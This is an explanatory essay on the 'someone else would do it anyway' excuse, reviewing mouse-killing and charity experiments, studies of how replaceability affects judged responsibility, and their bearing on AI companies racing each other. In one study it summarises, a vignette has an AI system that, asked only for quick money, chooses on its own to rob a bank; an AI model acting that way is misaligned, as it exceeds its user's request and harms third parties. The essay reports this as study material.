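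Experiments can show how much the excuse changes what people do, and how people judge someone when another person was ready to do the same thing, but not whether the excuse is a good one.

### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered 124 people in Bonn €10 each to let a healthy young mouse be gassed. Deciding alone, 46 per cent accepted. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Among the sellers in these pairs, 72 per cent accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76 per cent of sellers did, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

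The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and the laboratory would otherwise have gassed them all. Someone who took the money killed a mouse that would have lived if they had refused, but it would also have died if the experiment had never taken place. Participants learned about the mice's original fate only afterwards, so it can't have influenced their choices.

Falk suggested that the replacement excuse helped to explain the results. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, he says that people in markets with many traders may tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. The release adds that markets made little difference to decisions about morally neutral goods, which people can trade without needing an excuse.

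But most of the rise had already happened in the pairs, where the excuse wasn't available because either person could save the mouse by refusing. Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013) reports that the larger market also drove down the price of a mouse's life. The lower price is weak evidence of worse morals, since nine sellers competing for seven buyers would undercut each other whatever they were selling.

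Another, simpler problem was that people deciding alone chose once, while the traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any of them. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. In the experiment, 404 people in Zurich could each agree with a partner to split 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, a leprosy patient in India would lose a 60-franc donation for surgery. The table shows how many accepted 10 francs or less.

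| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **No market** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. About 60 per cent of the people who decided ten times without a market changed their price at least once, so counting only their lowest price made them look more selfish than they usually were. When each person's median price is used instead, 57 per cent accepted 10 francs or less over ten rounds, both with and without a market. That is still more than in a single round, perhaps because people who have behaved well once feel free to behave worse later.

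The 2013 experiment is therefore poor evidence that people act on the excuse that someone else would do it. Better evidence comes from experiments that change only whether a person's refusal would change the outcome.

### When one person is enough

Falk and Szech ran such an experiment with Thomas Neuber. They put 128 people into groups of eight and entrusted eight mice to each group. Everyone chose between €10 and nothing at the same time, without talking. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died.

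In these groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse. The difference is barely statistically significant. Both studies probably use the same control group, because the number of people and the percentage match the 2013 experiment.

All the mice died in every group, mostly because the rule spared them only if every member refused to kill them. If people in groups had behaved like people deciding alone, each group would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of saving its mice. Even if each member had been 90 per cent likely to refuse, the mice would have died more often than not.

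Falk and colleagues also asked participants how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, which is the only case in which their own refusal would be pivotal. In their model, someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

value of saving the mice × chance of being pivotal ≤ €10

For example, a person who values the eight mice at €50 should refuse the money only if she thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that everyone else will refuse too. People's choices fitted this pattern fairly well. The less pivotal they felt, the more often they took the money (a rank correlation of −0.54). But about 18 per cent of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused.

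A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money was enough to cancel a joint donation of €120, 58.3 per cent kept it. When the groups learned the result and chose again, that share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the choices of people deciding alone hardly changed.

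In another version, members chose one after another and could see whether anyone had already destroyed the donation. Overall, 72 per cent took the €10. Once the donation was gone, only 8 of 153 people turned the money down. But the people who went first took it only 43 per cent of the time, about as often as people deciding alone. They may have hoped to set an example, or been reluctant to be seen destroying the donation. In the second round, 77 per cent of them took the money.

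Participants greatly overestimated their own importance. Given how people chose in the first round of the simultaneous charity game, a member had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being in a group where the other seven all gave. In the sequential version, people who went first estimated their chance of being pivotal at 31 per cent on average, but it was closer to 12 per cent. Participants don't seem to have convinced themselves that they were powerless. Uninvolved observers who were paid for accuracy made similar estimates for the simultaneous game.

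People's choices could still be shaping their beliefs, rather than the other way around. Someone who would never kill a mouse for €10 may assume that others wouldn't either, and therefore feel pivotal. To rule this out, experimenters have to change what people believe and see whether they act differently.

### Does a clear norm stop people?

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) studied markets in which each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. They led some traders to believe that many others would trade by showing them selected results from earlier sessions. These traders then traded more themselves.

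The main experiment compared three markets. Each person could trade one unit in the first and up to three in the second. In the third, anyone could serve the whole market, so if one trader held back, another could make every trade in their place. The share of people who tried to trade for tiny gains was 16 per cent in the first market, 32 per cent in the second and 83 per cent in the third.

A few ruthless traders could explain a high volume of trade, but not why 83 per cent of people took part. The outcome was just as bad when Ziegler and colleagues ran the third market with only people of middling selfishness, who knew that the others were like them.

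After the experiment, these people agreed that trading was wrong and rated it about equally inappropriate in all three markets. Yet they had traded much more often when someone else could take their place.

This fits poorly with an earlier finding. In the 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported a "clear pattern" from a series of experiments. People did not use the replacement excuse if a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but where no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so instead. In the 2023 version, Bartling and Özdemir conclude more cautiously that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

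The cautious version is easier to reconcile with the UNICEF markets. A norm may restrain people in some settings, but it clearly doesn't always do so, even when most people recognise it. AI companies publicly agree on a good deal about how a careful developer should behave, and they can go on agreeing even as each departs from those standards because it expects the others to.

### Judging someone who had a replacement

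People hold others less responsible when a replacement was readily available, but still hold them substantially responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people to imagine a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. Each ship gets built, and all three contribute equally. The village may have several other carpenters but only one other tailor. Participants rated each worker's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100.

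Wu and Gerstenberg's model predicts that responsibility falls as replaceability rises. If replacement number i would have been available with probability pᵢ, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a carpenter has one possible replacement, who is 75 per cent likely to be free, the carpenter's replaceability is 0.75. A second such replacement raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.98, so the first adds the most.

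In each of three experiments, 50 people judged workers and another 50 judged gears in a machine. The gears could also have spares. The last two columns show the correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings.

| What varied | Workers | Gears |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Number and availability of replacements | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Both, plus the contributor's own availability | 0.92 | 0.98 |

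These correlations are impressive, but Wu and Gerstenberg tuned the probabilities to fit the ratings, and averaging hides disagreement among participants. In the first experiment, a model that leaves out replacements fit 31 of the 100 participants better. One of them explained that the ship needed all three trades, so all three workers shared the success equally, no matter how many others were available.

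The effects were also modest. In the second experiment, a worker whose four replacements were probably free scored about 63, and one whose four were all busy scored about 70. In the first, the fitted model predicts about 88 points for a worker with no possible replacement and about 60 for one who was certain to be replaced. If people were responsible only for the difference they make, as the third step of the replacement excuse claims, the worker who was certain to be replaced would score zero.

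In the third experiment, participants tended to assign more responsibility to contributors who had been likely to help, though the effect for workers was too uncertain to rely on. Some participants guessed that a busy carpenter had put in less effort, and others guessed that a busy carpenter must be skilled.

Wu and Gerstenberg originally wrote that they had assigned participants at random to judge workers or gears. *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* (2025) reports that the first 50 people in each experiment actually judged workers and the next 50 judged gears. Differences between the ratings of workers and gears may therefore reflect who signed up first. This problem affects the main finding less, because each participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

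A larger limitation is that all the outcomes were good, since every ship got built and every machine worked. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes in the same way, but they didn't test this. Participants also made similar adjustments for replaceability when rating gears, which nobody can blame, so the ratings probably measure how much something contributed to an outcome more than how much praise or blame anyone deserves.

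If people do treat praise and blame alike, a company that asks for less blame because a rival would soon have built the same dangerous model should also expect less credit for the medicines that model helps to discover.

### Blaming a developer that raced

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about a developer in a hurry. In their story, a user tells an AI system to break into accounts at a bank, and it does. The developer had discovered during testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave these average ratings out of 100:

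| | Caused the harm | Deserves blame | Could foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | 86 | 88 | 71 |
| **Developer** | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| **AI system** | 54 | 49 | 53 |

Participants blamed the developer nearly as much as the criminal, and thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. The criminal received no less blame than in an earlier study with much the same story but no developer (87). Participants didn't treat blame as a fixed amount to share out, which agrees with Parfit's view of the two gunmen.

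In a second story, the user asked only for quick money, the AI system chose to rob the bank, and the developer had skipped proper safety tests. Participants judged the developer about as harshly as in the first story. This time, the developer's presence in the story reduced the blame on the user, who had asked for nothing illegal, but it barely affected ratings of the AI system.

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the theft would have been without each party. In the first story, participants gave the theft a 59 per cent chance without the user and a 29 per cent chance without the developer, yet they blamed the user more. This suggests that people base blame on more than the difference someone makes. The evidence is weak, though, because in the earlier study, which had no developer, participants gave the theft only about a 24 per cent chance without the user.

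The stories mention competitors but leave out whether any of them would have released an equally dangerous system. The results show that people don't accept a race alone as an excuse. It remains untested how far blame would fall if people knew that a rival's system would have robbed the same bank a month later.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

The clearest lesson for AI companies is that people behave worse when they believe others will do the harm anyway, even if they think the act is wrong. This probably applies to engineers and executives as well as students. It is much harder to estimate how large the effect would be at AI companies, because participants let a mouse be killed or gave up a small donation for a few euros, while AI companies weigh billions of dollars against harms that could include many deaths. Larger gains make the excuse more tempting but larger harms make it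 less so, and experiments with €10 can't show which effect is stronger.

Participants also knew exactly who could replace them and under what rules, whereas an AI company has to guess what its rivals can do and how soon. Some of those guesses are more profitable for the company than others. The mouse and charity experiments found no sign of self-serving beliefs, but so little money was at stake that people had little reason to deceive themselves.

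In the group experiments, once one person had taken the money, the mice were going to die, so a second person who took it did no further harm. Another AI company usually adds to the danger, so it has a weaker excuse than the participants had.

Their excuse was factually sound, because almost none of them could have saved the mice by refusing. But Falk and colleagues estimate that participants valued the eight mice at about €71 on average, and each participant received at most €10 for losing them. By their own valuations, nearly everyone ended up worse off than if all had refused, like the two companies in the payoff table that race because each expects the other to. Whether a true excuse also clears them of blame depends on the philosophical and legal tests of responsibility, not on how many people acted on it.

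The participants sat in separate rooms or cubicles and could not talk, make agreements or change the rules. If one refusal had been enough to save the mice, the same choices would have saved them in about 99 of 100 groups. AI companies, by contrast, can speak to each other in public and can ask governments for different rules or lobby against them.
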